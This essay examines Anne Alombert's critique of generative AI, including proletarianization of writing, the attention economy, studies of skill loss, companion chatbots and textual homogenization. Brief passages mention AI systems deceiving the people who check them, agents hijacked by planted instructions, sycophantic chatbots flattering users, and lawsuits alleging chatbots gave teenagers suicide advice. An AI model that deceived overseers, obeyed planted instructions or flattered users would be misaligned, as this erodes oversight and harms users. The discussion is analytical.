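# Anne Alombert's critique of generative AI and "digital schizophrenia"

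## Who Anne Alombert is and what she means by "digital schizophrenia"

Anne Alombert is a French philosopher of technology who teaches at Université Paris 8. She argues that generative AI, software that produces text or images on request, automates thinking and expression much as earlier machines automated manual work, and that the danger is what people and societies lose as a result. In her view, whether machines will ever become intelligent is the wrong question. She uses "digital schizophrenia", the title phrase of a book she published in 2023, to describe a split in how societies present and live with digital technology. The phrase is a metaphor and does not refer to mental illness.

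Alombert trained at the École Normale Supérieure in Lyon and wrote her doctoral thesis on the human and the technical in the work of the French philosophers Gilbert Simondon and Jacques Derrida. According to her curriculum vitae, Université Paris 8's *Anne Alombert*, she sat from 2021 to 2025 on the Conseil national du numérique (National Digital Council), which advises the French government, and belongs to a scientific committee of the country's data-protection authority. She also contributed to the council's book *Civilisation numérique, ouvrons le débat !*, which according to *Interview Anne Alombert (CNNUM)* (2022) drew together a year's work on topics such as false information and how digital technologies change the circulation of knowledge.

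Her largest influence is Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020), a philosopher who held that human beings think with and through their tools. Alombert worked with him and co-wrote *Bifurquer* (2020), a collective book he directed. She published *Schizophrénie numérique* in 2023, then a study of Stiegler's thought and *De la bêtise artificielle* ("On Artificial Stupidity") in 2025. By "stupidity" she means a loss of mental capacities and, above all, a collective loss of meaning. She doesn't mean that the machines are stupid, and in Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine's *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (2026) she compares asking whether an algorithm is stupid or intelligent to asking whether a chair is sitting or standing.

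The publication date of the English edition of the 2023 book, a collection of essays translated by Daniel Ross, is unclear. A review appeared in April 2025, but K. Verlag's series page, *Pensées soignées*, later listed the book for spring 2026, and the publisher's page for *Digital Schizophrenia & Other Essays* (2026) gives 11 September 2026.

### The vocabulary she inherited

One case can carry most of the concepts: a person who has to make a speech.

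In Plato's *Phaedrus*, the Egyptian god Theuth offers King Thamous writing as a remedy for memory. As Alombert retells the story in *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?* (2025), Theuth has a good case, because living memory is inexact and dies with its owner, while a written text preserves a speech word for word for generations. Thamous answers that citizens who can rely on the text will stop training their memories and will recite things they have not understood. Alombert draws three harms from his answer. Speakers lose the capacity to remember. The knowledge in the speech stops developing, because people change what they know mainly by recalling it and putting it in their own words. And the sophists, who were paid teachers of rhetoric, gain power over an audience with persuasive speeches that they neither composed nor understood.

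Plato called writing a *pharmakon*, a Greek word that means both remedy and poison. Derrida and Stiegler both built on this ambiguity, and Stiegler applied the word to every technology that records, from the alphabet to radio, television and digital data. Alombert concludes that any technology that supports a mental capacity can also weaken it. She finds the same idea in Immanuel Kant, who in 1784 mocked the reader who has a book to do his understanding for him. In *Pharmacologie de l'« intelligence artificielle »*, Alombert (2025) updates Kant's satire to describe a user who need not think as long as he can pay for his ChatGPT subscription.

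An obvious objection is that writing spread despite Thamous's warning, and philosophy and science flourished on it. We know about the warning only because Plato wrote it down. Alombert can accept all of that, since a pharmakon is also a remedy. But if every technology can help and harm, no outcome counts against the concept, and the claim that a particular technology is doing more harm than good needs its own evidence. Philippe Lemoine, a French entrepreneur and essayist, raised a version of this point when he asked her why, having begun her book with remedy and poison, she started from the poison when it came to AI. Alombert replied that she had wanted to push back against entrepreneurs who sell chatbots as the cure for loneliness or a shortage of teachers. She added that algorithmic technology is a pharmakon, but that it becomes a poison in the hands of companies that pursue only their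 own profit, which she thinks is happening now. Her pessimism therefore rests on a judgement about an industry, which can't be settled by appealing to Plato.

*Organology* is Stiegler's term for studying minds as formed by the relations between brains, tools and social institutions. A speaker's eloquence depends partly on the brain, but also on an alphabet, something to write on, a school that taught the use of both, and an audience with habits of listening. Without these, the same brain does something else. Alombert cites Maryanne Wolf, an American researcher on the neuroscience of reading, for the view that moving from print to screens alters the connections that form in the brain. In the English essays she even writes that "the mind is simply not a thing at all", since its activities circulate between people and their media. On this view human intelligence has always been artificial, from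 knapped flints to ChatGPT, so a contest between "human intelligence" and "artificial intelligence" compares two things that never existed separately.

*Proletarianization* is what happens when the circulation breaks down. *The problem is proletarianisation, not capitalism*, a critical article on Stiegler in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, traces the idea to Karl Marx's notes on machinery, which Stiegler read by way of Simondon. In a factory, the craftsman's knowledge of how to make the product goes into the machine. The worker who tends the machine never practises the skill, so never acquires it, and comes to depend on the equipment. For Stiegler, anyone who has lost knowledge in this way is a proletarian, whatever their class. He distinguished three losses, each adding to the ones before: practical skill under nineteenth-century industry, ways of living together under twentieth-century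 consumerism, and now the capacity to theorize.

Alombert extends the sequence to the writer. When our speaker asks ChatGPT for a speech, he hands over the work of imagining his listeners as well as his memory. Both the memories and the imagining differ from one person to the next, which is why she thinks expression reveals what is singular about someone. The program replaces them with probable sequences of words. Stiegler called proletarianization "an exteriorization without return", meaning that the skill passes into the machine and does not come back. Somebody who studies the machine's draft, argues with it and writes better next time has therefore not lost anything in his sense. Experiments would be needed to show whether most users do this.

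Marxists have also criticized Stiegler. The article in *Radical Philosophy* argues that he treats technology as the driver of history and neglects profit, and that he endorsed economically unjustifiable predictions about automation. It also reports the scholar John Hutnyk's doubts about a "universal" proletarianization that ignores actual inequalities. The complaint about profit applies less to Alombert, who repeatedly blames near-monopolies and their business models. But Hutnyk's doubts still apply to her. Her book discusses Kenyan workers who filtered material for AI systems for less than two dollars an hour, and a term that covers both them and an executive who has forgotten how to write a memo is too broad.

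### Where the split runs

In its description of the English edition, K. Verlag contrasts transhumanists' celebration of "intelligent machines" and "virtual reality" with a growing body of research on the harmful effects of screens and platforms and the capture of attention. Transhumanists hope to enhance human beings by technical means and perhaps to escape death. The publisher suggests that the myth of artificial intelligence may mask the crises of the digital age. Understood this way, digital schizophrenia is a gap between the story told about digital technology and the experience of using it. The same person can easily believe that devices like phones will augment the mind and be unable to finish an article on one.

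Alombert discussed the book in an interview in *La résistance, germe de l'espérance ?* (2023), an issue of En Question, a Belgian quarterly founded by Jesuits. She did not explain the title there, but she ended with a related complaint. She said that private companies have narrowed what digital tools let people do, and that people therefore talk about "the digital" in general, with either a completely naive belief in progress or a purely reactive belief in decline.

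In the review *Digital Schizophrenia & Other Essays by Anne Alombert*, Jason Q Han, a doctoral student in English at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, first places the split between "capitalo-transhumanists" and critics who think AI offends against the sanctity of human life. By the end of the review, the second camp consists of people who fear that AI will destroy the world. These are different groups, since someone can dislike the idea of a machine writing poetry without expecting extinction.

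Han's opening version is close to the two attitudes that Alombert described to En Question. His closing version fits badly with the rest of her work, because she treats the fear of a world-destroying AI as part of the transhumanist story. Both assume that a digital mind is coming. If digital schizophrenia were the quarrel between enthusiasts and doomsayers, both sides would share the same myth, and the term would leave out the ordinary users she writes about most, whose reading and writing are already changing. The gap between promise and experience therefore seems the better reading, with naive optimism and blanket rejection as two ways of avoiding a closer look. However, a publisher's blurb is thin support for a philosophical definition, and Han was writing about the essays themselves.

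### Persuasive technologies and the attention economy

The experience, as opposed to the promise, largely concerns attention. Han reports that Alombert takes the term "persuasive technologies" from B.J. Fogg, an American researcher who wrote about using computers to change what people think and do. She connects it with "nudge" theory, the view that because individuals often choose badly, someone should arrange their surroundings so that they choose better. She objects on political grounds that a government or company that steers people by cues doesn't need to convince them of anything, and so has no use for how they interpret their own situation.

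The large platforms make their money from advertising. Alombert (2024), in *Panser les écrans et les esprits*, begins her account of this business with television, citing Patrick Le Lay, head of the French channel TF1, who said in 2004 that his job was to sell Coca-Cola available brain time. Since the 2010s the platforms have added data collection, personal profiles and automatic suggestions. The longer a user stays, the more advertising a platform can sell, so its designers have a reason to remove every point at which the user might stop. Infinite scrolling, created by the American designer Aza Raskin, loads new posts automatically, so the user never has to decide to see another page. Other designs obstruct or mislead the user. Alombert gives the example of consent windows in which the button for accepting data collection is brightly coloured and the button for refusing is hard to find.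 European law now bans such "dark patterns", though she considers them closer to the rule than the exception.

To explain how this affects people, Alombert relies on the literary scholar Katherine Hayles, who in 2007 distinguished deep attention, the long concentration on one object that books encourage, from "hyper-attention", which is divided among many tasks. Alombert grants that hyper-attention is not harmful in itself, but says it can contribute to attention disorders. She also takes from Stiegler the claim that algorithms affect expectation. A recommendation algorithm chooses which posts a user sees based on the past behaviour of large numbers of people. It suggests something to want before the user has formed a wish of their own, and a user who accepts the suggestion moves a little closer to the average.

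Her most concrete evidence is a 2022 investigation of TikTok by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning organisation. The investigators set up accounts as thirteen-year-old girls and paused for a few seconds on videos about body image and mental health. Alombert says the feed showed videos connected with suicide about two minutes later. This is good evidence of what TikTok would show such an account, but it does not measure the effect on any actual child. Hayles's distinction, similarly, describes cultural change more than it measures anyone's concentration. Alombert's case about design and money is therefore much stronger than her case about lasting damage to the mind.

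### Why she will not say "artificial intelligence"

Alombert usually puts the phrase in quotation marks or writes "so-called" in front of it. In her 2025 essay, she groups it with "machine learning" and "conversational agent" as expressions that attribute human abilities to devices. She thinks these seemingly harmless metaphors serve a sales pitch, and points to Ray Kurzweil, the transhumanist and Google engineering director who has written since the 1990s about "spiritual machines" and a coming superintelligence.

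She has two predecessors in mind. Simondon, in his 1958 book on technical objects, criticised a "mythical representation of the robot", in which people imagine the machine as a double of man, with a soul and a separate existence, and forget that people design, build and use it. Georges Canguilhem, the philosopher of biology who supervised that work, returned to the matter in a 1980 lecture, "The Brain and Thought". He said that scientists may legitimately model the brain as a computer to find things out, but he objected when advertisers pick up the metaphor and "artificial brain" becomes a common phrase, because the anonymity of the machine then conceals the people who make the decisions.

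Alombert thinks the vocabulary has practical effects too. People who picture machines as persons start to debate rights for robots when they could be protecting workers who will lose their jobs. And if people say an AI "learns" from books and articles as a student would, it sounds odd to ask that the writers be paid.

Alombert interprets Alan Turing's 1950 paper as a forecast of machines that can deceive. Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with an "imitation game" of typed messages. In the opening version, a man and a woman answer an interrogator, the man tries to pass for the woman, and a computer then takes the man's place. Alombert stresses that the computer is therefore imitating someone who is himself pretending. Turing also allowed that calling such machines thinking machines would require a change in the meaning of "think". Later in the paper, he restates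 the game with a man in the woman's role, and the usual picture of a computer trying to pass for a human being owes more to that passage. Alombert's reading therefore fits the start of the paper better than the rest, although the computer has to pretend well to win either version.

She then takes up Simondon's argument about the calculator. A person and a calculator can both get 56 for seven times eight, but the calculator is an electronic device that works in a different system of numerals, so the matching result does not show that they performed the same operation. The same is true when a large language model, a program trained on masses of text to predict what comes next, produces a paragraph that a person might have written.

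The argument shows that the program does not do what we do in the way we do it. It does not rule out another kind of intelligence, just as a calculator can multiply even though it uses binary numerals. To reach her conclusion, Alombert also needs the premise that words like "speak" and "think" name an activity of interpretation, so that producing the right results is not enough for them to apply. She clearly believes this. Someone who thinks intelligence is simply the ability to solve problems will reject it, and facts about circuits can't settle the disagreement.

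At about this point, Lemoine objected that a meteorologist can model a storm without claiming to know every physical law behind it. If the model predicts rain at two o'clock tomorrow and it rains then, we call meteorology a science, and Lemoine asked why language should be held to a higher standard. Alombert answered that storms existed before meteorology, and that people likewise spoke before there were models of language and do not use those models to speak. The cases also differ in that a forecast does not produce the storm, whereas a language model produces sentences that people then adopt, as when someone accepts the word that a phone suggests.

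Lemoine was not satisfied and asked again how predicting thunder after a hot day differs from predicting that "chose" ("thing") will follow "ce n'est pas la même" ("it's not the same"). Alombert's second answer was that she can predict that nearly everyone will get up and go to work, but not that one man, after a nightmare or one quarrel too many with his boss, will stay at home this morning and change his life. If people keep accepting the likely word, their choices help make the prediction true, and the unlikely word disappears.

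This is a good answer to a question about social effects, and it identifies a real difference from the weather. It may even help Lemoine on the question of whether the machine speaks, because a generated sentence, unlike a simulated storm, is real, and people can read it, believe it or act on it. Her statement that algorithms always predict what is most probable is also too simple for current chatbots, which select somewhat randomly among likely continuations. Developers also train them further after the initial prediction stage.

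### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments. Elon Musk was among the signatories. In her 2025 essay, Alombert places the letter in the same mythology as Kurzweil's books because it raised the prospect of "digital minds" that might threaten the future of humanity. She had been kinder to it when she spoke to En Question in 2023, and her comments implied that the signatories had noticed something real. She called the letter a symptom of what Stiegler named "disruption", technical change too fast for a society to develop the knowledge and institutions it needs to adopt it.

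People who work on AI safety reply to the charge of mythology that their argument depends on what a system can do. A program that can carry out long tasks, write working code and mislead the people who check it could do great damage in pursuit of a badly chosen objective without being conscious. On this view, "digital minds" was a loose phrase that the argument doesn't need. Henri Verdier, a former French ambassador for digital affairs and the third participant in the 2026 conversation, came close to saying this when he remarked that talk of an AI starting a nuclear war always begins from the AI having no grasp of reality at all. Alombert's own interpretation of Turing supports the same point, since a machine that can deceive is a safety problem whether or not anyone calls it intelligent. She also argues from capability when she warns that AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf,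 are open to attack through instructions planted in the text they read.

So the charge applies to some of the letter's rhetoric but doesn't address the main argument for worrying. Canguilhem's point is harder to answer. A sentence about what "AI" will do to humanity leaves out companies, managers and investors, so readers can conclude that nobody in particular is responsible. A safety researcher could agree with all of this and still want the pause.

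## What delegating writing and conversation does to the user

### From memory to expression

For Alombert, the harm to users begins with writing. In her essay retelling the *Phaedrus*, she argues that people write from what they remember and have lived through, and that they must imagine a reader, even one who doesn't exist. Writing a letter of condolence, for example, means recalling the dead man and guessing how his widow will take each line. People who let a text generator write for them no longer do either. Alombert compares them to the Greek citizens who stopped training their memories, and argues that they risk losing the ability to express themselves.

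In her July 2025 article in the journal *Cahiers de Psychologie Politique*, Alombert also argues that users who get into the habit of writing with the program can't do without it. She calls this the proletarianization of expression, because the knowledge of how to write or speak passes from the user into the software.

The citizens in Thamous's warning gave up only their memory. A citizen reciting from a scroll no longer had to remember the speech, but somebody had still composed it with listeners in mind. Alombert adds that people can now delegate composing to the machine as well, and imagination with it. In a 2026 conversation with Verdier and Lemoine, Alombert described the extreme case, a chain in which one AI writes the prompt for a second, whose output becomes the prompt for a third, and nobody interprets any of it.

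All this applies to someone who types one line and pastes in the result. It applies less to someone who drafts a page, asks for criticism and rewrites it. Even writing a prompt takes some memory and imagination if the user has to explain who the widow is. Whether the unused ability weakens depends on how much practice a person needs to keep a skill, and on whether the program replaces all their writing or only the emails to the insurance company. These are empirical questions, and Alombert relies on one experiment to answer them.

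### The MIT experiment

The experiment is reported in *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), an MIT Media Lab preprint posted before peer review. Fifty-four people wrote short essays on questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. Eighteen used ChatGPT, eighteen used a search engine and eighteen used no tools. They had twenty minutes per essay and stayed in the same group for three sessions. The researchers recorded brain activity through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) and used the recordings to estimate "connectivity", roughly how strongly the signal at one electrode drives the signal at another.

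Connectivity was strongest and most widespread in the people writing unaided, intermediate in the search group and weakest in the ChatGPT group. The ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays. After the first session, none of them could correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written. By the third session, only six of the eighteen still failed. They may have learned to expect the question, but if the deficit built up with use, it should have grown.

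Eighteen participants swapped conditions in a fourth session. Those who had used ChatGPT now wrote alone, and their brain connectivity was reduced in the alpha and beta frequency ranges. Those who had written alone now used ChatGPT, and they remembered more. The researchers called the apparent harm of relying on the tool "cognitive debt". The metaphor comes from software, and *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) recounts that Ward Cunningham used "debt" in 1992 for the later consequences of shipping immature code. A borrower can repay a debt, so the study's metaphor is milder than Stiegler's exteriorization without return.

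Alombert's *Cahiers* article goes much further than the preprint. She writes that using ChatGPT produces "cerebral atrophy", that regions involved in creative thought are no longer activated, and that returning to normal brain activity becomes very difficult. These phrases come from a French magazine's summary, which she cites in a footnote, and the experiment doesn't support them. Atrophy is a wasting of tissue, which nobody measured. The experiment found a difference between groups, which doesn't show that any region was inactive. The former ChatGPT users wrote only one essay without it, so nobody knows whether their brain activity would have returned to normal as they wrote more.

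The researchers have discouraged this kind of reading. Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) ask people not to use words such as "brain rot", "harm" and "damage" about the study in *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*. On the project's website, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, they warn that their participants came from a few neighbouring universities, used one chatbot and did one kind of task, and that EEG can't precisely locate activity deep in the brain. They leave long-term effects on memory, creativity and fluency to future work. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* quotes Kosmyna on the effects of habitual use: "We don't have any of these answers in this paper."

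Outside critics found more problems. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that the design needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. The preprint allows for up to a thousand statistical tests but doesn't make clear how it corrected for them. In two places, it reports opposite results for quoting in the fourth session. A "significant connection" in the study means a link stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer of them did not necessarily have less brain activity. In the fourth session, participants wrote on topics they had seen before, which could have changed their brain activity regardless of the tool they used.

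Stanković and colleagues point out that the search-engine group were as able to quote their essays as the unaided group, which they count as evidence against the idea that more delegation means more cognitive debt. But this may help Alombert's case, because someone using a search engine still has to choose among sources, interpret them and write the sentences, the activities she says a text generator removes. If the result held up in a bigger study, it would suggest that the effect depends on which part of the work people hand over.

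By June 2026 Alombert had become a little more careful. She told Verdier and Lemoine that the study was "perhaps not representative", then repeated that people used to ChatGPT have much more difficulty writing by themselves. The study's design is a bigger problem than its sample. In the first three sessions these people wrote their essays with the tool, so the scores can't show how well they write without it. Only a handful of them later wrote an essay unaided, and one essay each is very little to go on.

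### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Stiegler's concept covers both the craftsman who forgets his trade and the young worker who never learns it. These cases should be assessed separately, and the evidence for the second is better. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), ran a randomized trial with nearly a thousand Turkish high school students practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved far more practice problems than those without one, but when it was taken away for an exam, they did 17% worse than classmates who had never had it. A second version, which gave hints and held back answers, largely removed the harm, although its users did no better in the exam than students who had worked without AI.

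That exam came soon after the practice, so it couldn't measure longer effects. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool that helps people reflect on their use of AI, describes an analysis of 3.2 million exchanges with an adaptive tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could do for them. They also did worse on later supervised questions, and the effect lasted. Students weren't randomly assigned, so other changes in those years could have contributed, but the scale and the supervised testing make this much stronger support for Alombert than the brain recordings. The likely mechanism is that students who skip the studying don't learn the material, rather than that their abilities atrophy.

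The best evidence that skilled people can get worse at a task after using AI comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish endoscopists who had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, the share of examinations in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from about 28% to 22%. The study compared examinations before and after AI was introduced, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, experienced professionals can lose some of an ability within months. It is unknown whether this also happens to people who have written well for decades.

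The most relevant trial on writing counts against Alombert's critique. In *Learning not cheating* (2025), Benjamin Lira and colleagues randomly assigned people to practise writing cover letters with or without an AI tool, then had everyone write one unaided the next day. The AI group had made less effort during practice but wrote better letters. In a second experiment, people who only looked at an AI-written example did just as well, which suggests that people learned from seeing a good example. In Stiegler's terms, they internalized a skill that had been externalized in the machine. But the trial tested people only a day later, and on cover letters, which are highly standardized. It doesn't address Alombert's worry about what is singular in a person's expression.

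People may behave differently when nobody designs their practice. In *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a survey of 299 students in science and technical subjects, Choudhuri and colleagues suggest a "cognitive debt cycle": students delegate, become less able to work alone, and so delegate more. This is almost exactly Alombert's sequence, but they offer it as a possibility and did not measure a loss of ability. Their more solid finding is that neither seniority nor experience with AI reliably made students more careful users. That counts against the assumption that people will work out for themselves how to regain the skill.

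The evidence supports a narrower claim than Alombert's. Chatbots can stop beginners from learning when their answers replace practice, and some tools may weaken experts' skills. Nobody has shown that generating text with AI makes a competent writer lose the ability to write.

### From attention to attachment

Alombert sees chatbots as the next stage of the business of selling users' attention. A feed keeps people's attention by choosing what to show them, while a chatbot can also do so by making them fond of it. She calls this an economy of attachment in the 2026 conversation. The clearest case is companion apps, and she cites Replika, a San Francisco company that offers a virtual friend at any hour and claims ten million customers. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, built the first version to imitate how her best friend wrote, after he died. Alombert interprets this as a refusal to accept the loss.

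People's attachment to chatbots predates generative AI. In the mid-1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements back into questions. He was astonished that short exchanges with so simple a program could induce delusional thinking in normal people. The tendency to treat a computer's behaviour as human is now called the "ELIZA effect". Alombert argues that companies exploit this weakness for profit, above all by having chatbots say "I". In her view, it is too late for a chatbot to then say that it isn't human, because speakers use "I" to refer to themselves and so the word implies a self. She wants chatbots to stop using it.

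A chatbot's use of "I" may matter less than Alombert thinks. People give names to cars and robot vacuum cleaners, which never say "I", and Verdier pointed to chatbots' constant apologies and assurances that the user is right, which seem to have at least as strong an effect. A simple experiment could test this by giving two groups the same chatbot, with and without the first person, and comparing how attached they become.

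Alombert's deeper objection is that users don't have to make any effort to get along with a chatbot. Other people disagree, get bored, misunderstand and sometimes don't want to listen, so dealing with them takes patience and tact. Alombert thinks relationships change people through these frictions. In the *Cahiers* article, she predicts that users accustomed to instant, tailored replies will become impatient and self-centred. This would be another form of proletarianization, in which users lose social skills rather than the ability to write.

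Alombert compares the user to Narcissus, who mistook his reflection for another person and fell in love with it. Drawing on the legal historian and psychoanalyst Pierre Legendre, she says that recognizing one's reflection as an image teaches a person that he is divided from himself and needs others. In her view, a chatbot's user doesn't learn this because he mistakes an algorithmic reflection for another person. But many users know they are talking to software. Ovid's version of the myth fits them better than Alombert's, since his Narcissus realizes that the reflection is his own and still can't leave the pool.

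The mirror comparison also fits poorly with her account of writing, in which a chatbot produces the average of what masses of people have written, shaped by its owner's preferences, so that Elon Musk's Grok and ChatGPT write differently. The two descriptions are compatible only if the mirror refers to the chatbot's agreement with the user and not to its wording, which comes from elsewhere. The comparison therefore describes flattery, which developers can turn up or down.

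Alombert's other comparison comes from the English psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott, who used the term "transitional object" for the blanket or teddy bear that a small child can't sleep without. The child treats it as partly an extension of itself and partly a thing in the world, and finds comfort in it when the mother is away. The object helps the child accept that she is a separate person, and eventually it stops mattering. Alombert takes this to mean that without separation there can be fusion but no relationship. She calls virtual companions "anti-transitional objects" because they return users to a stage at which the world doesn't resist their wishes.

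Like a companion app, a teddy bear is always available and never resists its user's wishes. The child supplies the bear's half of the conversation. The difference between the bear and the app must therefore lie in what happens later. Children outgrow the bear, and its manufacturer has already been paid, whereas the app's maker earns more the longer a customer stays. Calling the app "anti-transitional" is thus a prediction that users won't move on, or will find other people harder to deal with if they do.

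### What trials have found about loneliness

Alombert mentions American lawsuits alleging that chatbots gave teenagers advice about suicide and discouraged them from confiding in anyone else. In August 2025, for example, the parents of Adam Raine, who had killed himself at sixteen, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. The company denies that the chatbot caused his death. Such cases matter a great deal for safety, but they don't show how companions affect most users.

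The largest trial is reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues from OpenAI and MIT. It followed 981 people for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Alombert would expect this, but the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. People assigned personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those assigned open-ended ones, but tended to be less emotionally dependent. If attachment were a single process that grew with intimacy, loneliness and dependence should have changed in the same direction.

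In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that a session with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. A further study found reductions over a week. Alombert is therefore wrong if she means that companions don't relieve loneliness at all. But her claim concerns how people's social abilities change after months or years, and a week is too short to test it.

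Her point about friction has better support. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Myra Cheng and colleagues had people discuss conflicts from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly, so a company that follows its users' ratings will tend to build the version that is worse for them. The less flattering chatbot did less harm, so the study fits Alombert's case against the industry better than her suggestion that any conversation with a machine is a conversation with oneself.

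### Study aids, inclusion and the classroom

Lemoine asked whether AI might help people who lack the manners and turns of phrase that a society uses to sort its members, for instance when they write a CV. Alombert replied that, to some extent, it could help people who struggle with a language or a register, and perhaps spare them some discrimination. But she would rather societies became more inclusive by reducing economic inequality and strengthening public services. She also warned that free versions may not stay free, that not everyone can afford the best ones, and that users can quickly become dependent.

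These warnings are fair, but they don't help an immigrant whose job application is due on Friday. He can use the chatbot and still vote for better public services. Alombert herself praises a project by the artist Judith Deschamps, who trained a language model on her conversations with elderly people, some of them ill, so that it could help them tell their stories. She likes the setting, where an artist is present and no company is trying to keep anyone hooked. Few people who find writing hard will have access to anything similar.

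Verdier said that teachers worry about cheating, but that it is also very common for French students to load a course into a chatbot and have it help them cram. Alombert agreed and said that teachers should encourage such active uses. She concedes more here than she acknowledges, because a student who has ChatGPT quiz him on Kant is exercising his memory with the same commercial service that she accuses of weakening it. The harm therefore can't come only from how companies design the product, though she tends to suggest that it does.

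Her condition is that people learn the basics first. They should count on their fingers and do written multiplication before using a calculator, and learn to write with a pencil, handle syntax and construct an argument before writing prompts. Verdier added that French naval officers begin their training on a sailing ship. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn’t ‘making us stupid’* drew a similar lesson from the MIT study, that chatbots seem to help people who have already done the hard work of learning and may keep others from learning. The Turkish trial offers similar evidence. Alombert overstates the principle when she says that one must retrace the whole past evolution of technology, since people can learn to type without first learning to write with a quill. But as a rule about the order in which schools teach skills, it is probably the best-supported part of her case.

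Her advice on assessment is shakier. She wants teachers to reward singular interpretations and collective work instead of individual performance on standardized exercises, because she thinks nobody can automate what is singular and collective. She also objects to replacing teachers with adaptive learning apps, because these test only individual, standardized skills. But a chatbot can produce an eccentric reading of Kant on request, and students working in a group can use one too. Researchers also used supervised, standardized questions to find the lasting harm in the tutoring data. A teacher who wanted to know whether an interpretation was the student's own could ask the student to defend it aloud, without the text.

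## What automated text does to culture and public trust

Alombert wants teachers to reward a student's own interpretation partly because she thinks cultures depend on such interpretations. In her view, painting, cooking and football change when somebody departs from the usual way and others follow, sometimes decades later. In her 2025 essay on collective AI, she argues that text generators threaten this process in four steps. A language model produces the expressions most probable given past texts. People who use it conform to its predictions. Unusual expressions then become rarer, and a culture loses the material it needs to renew itself. Finally, the generated text goes online and into the training data of later models, which calculate probabilities from text that was already probable. Lemoine, borrowing a phrase from her book, called the outcome uniformity "squared" and compared the web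 to overfarmed soil.

She could be wrong about one step and right about the others, so they need separate tests.

### How a model picks a word

Alombert's claim that prediction eliminates everything singular overlooks the random element in a chatbot's choice of words. At each point the model gives every candidate for the next word a score, z, and the program converts the scores into probabilities:

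p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

Here p_i is the probability of word i, the sum runs over all the candidates, and T is the "temperature", a number that the developer or user sets. The program then draws a word at random according to these probabilities. Suppose three words could complete "time is a", and at T = 1 "river" has a probability of 60%, "thief" 30% and "weaver" 10%. Lowering T to 0.5 changes these to about 78%, 20% and 2%. Raising it to 2 gives about 47%, 33% and 19%. As T approaches zero, the probability of "river" approaches 100%.

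At T = 1 and these odds, the chance of drawing the likeliest word ten times in a row is about 0.6%. At that temperature, a model that had learned its training data perfectly would use an expression about 1% of the time if it appeared 1% of the time in the data. So being rare in the data isn't enough to make an expression disappear, contrary to Alombert's claim.

However, developers often narrow the range. Under a common setting called "top-p", the program keeps only the most likely words, up to a chosen total probability. If the total is 90%, "river" and "thief" fill it between them and "weaver" has no chance. Training on people's ratings of answers narrows the range further. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment by Vishakh Padmakumar and He He in which people wrote argumentative essays alone, with a basic language model, or with a version tuned on human feedback.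 Only the tuned version made the essays more alike. If that holds generally, much of the narrowing comes from what companies do to a model after it has learned to predict. That would support Alombert's case against the industry but weaken her argument that prediction itself is to blame.

Alombert could reply that a high sampling temperature produces only odd words that nobody meant, and that an expression is singular because of the life of the person who expressed it. That seems right, but then her objection is that no person is speaking, and her point about statistics adds little to it.

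### How much the answers resemble each other

Language models can repeat the same ideas in different words. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, fifty times each. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, one model's fifty answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time involved a river, and two models from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Even when the researchers raised the temperature to 2 and used a sampling method designed to add variety, 61% of pairs of answers still scored above 0.8.

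Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the metaphor request with fifteen newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers, and in about 90% of the earlier team's answers that they re-examined, so they don't dispute that the answers are concentrated. They object to the reference point Jiang and colleagues used, the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is naturally close to zero. Two answers to the same request share a subject and a format, and Schaeffer's team found that 20 to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity even when they expressed different ideas. The original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

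Neither team asked people the same questions, which is a serious gap. Marcus Aurelius compared time to a river in the second century, and 750 people asked for a metaphor on demand might well do the same. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve subjects Schaeffer's team tried. The team could raise the measured variety by changing only the prompt, so users who want a different metaphor can get one, though most people who want a quick paragraph probably won't try.

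### Whether people conform

Alombert's second step is that people make a prediction come true by accepting the suggested word, the effect she described to Lemoine. She calls such predictions "performative". In her *Cahiers* article, she applies this to stereotypes, citing a Unesco study of how language models portray women, and to academic prose, citing research suggesting that scientists who write with ChatGPT come to use words typical of its output more often. She concludes that we will all end up writing, speaking and thinking like ChatGPT or one of its competitors.

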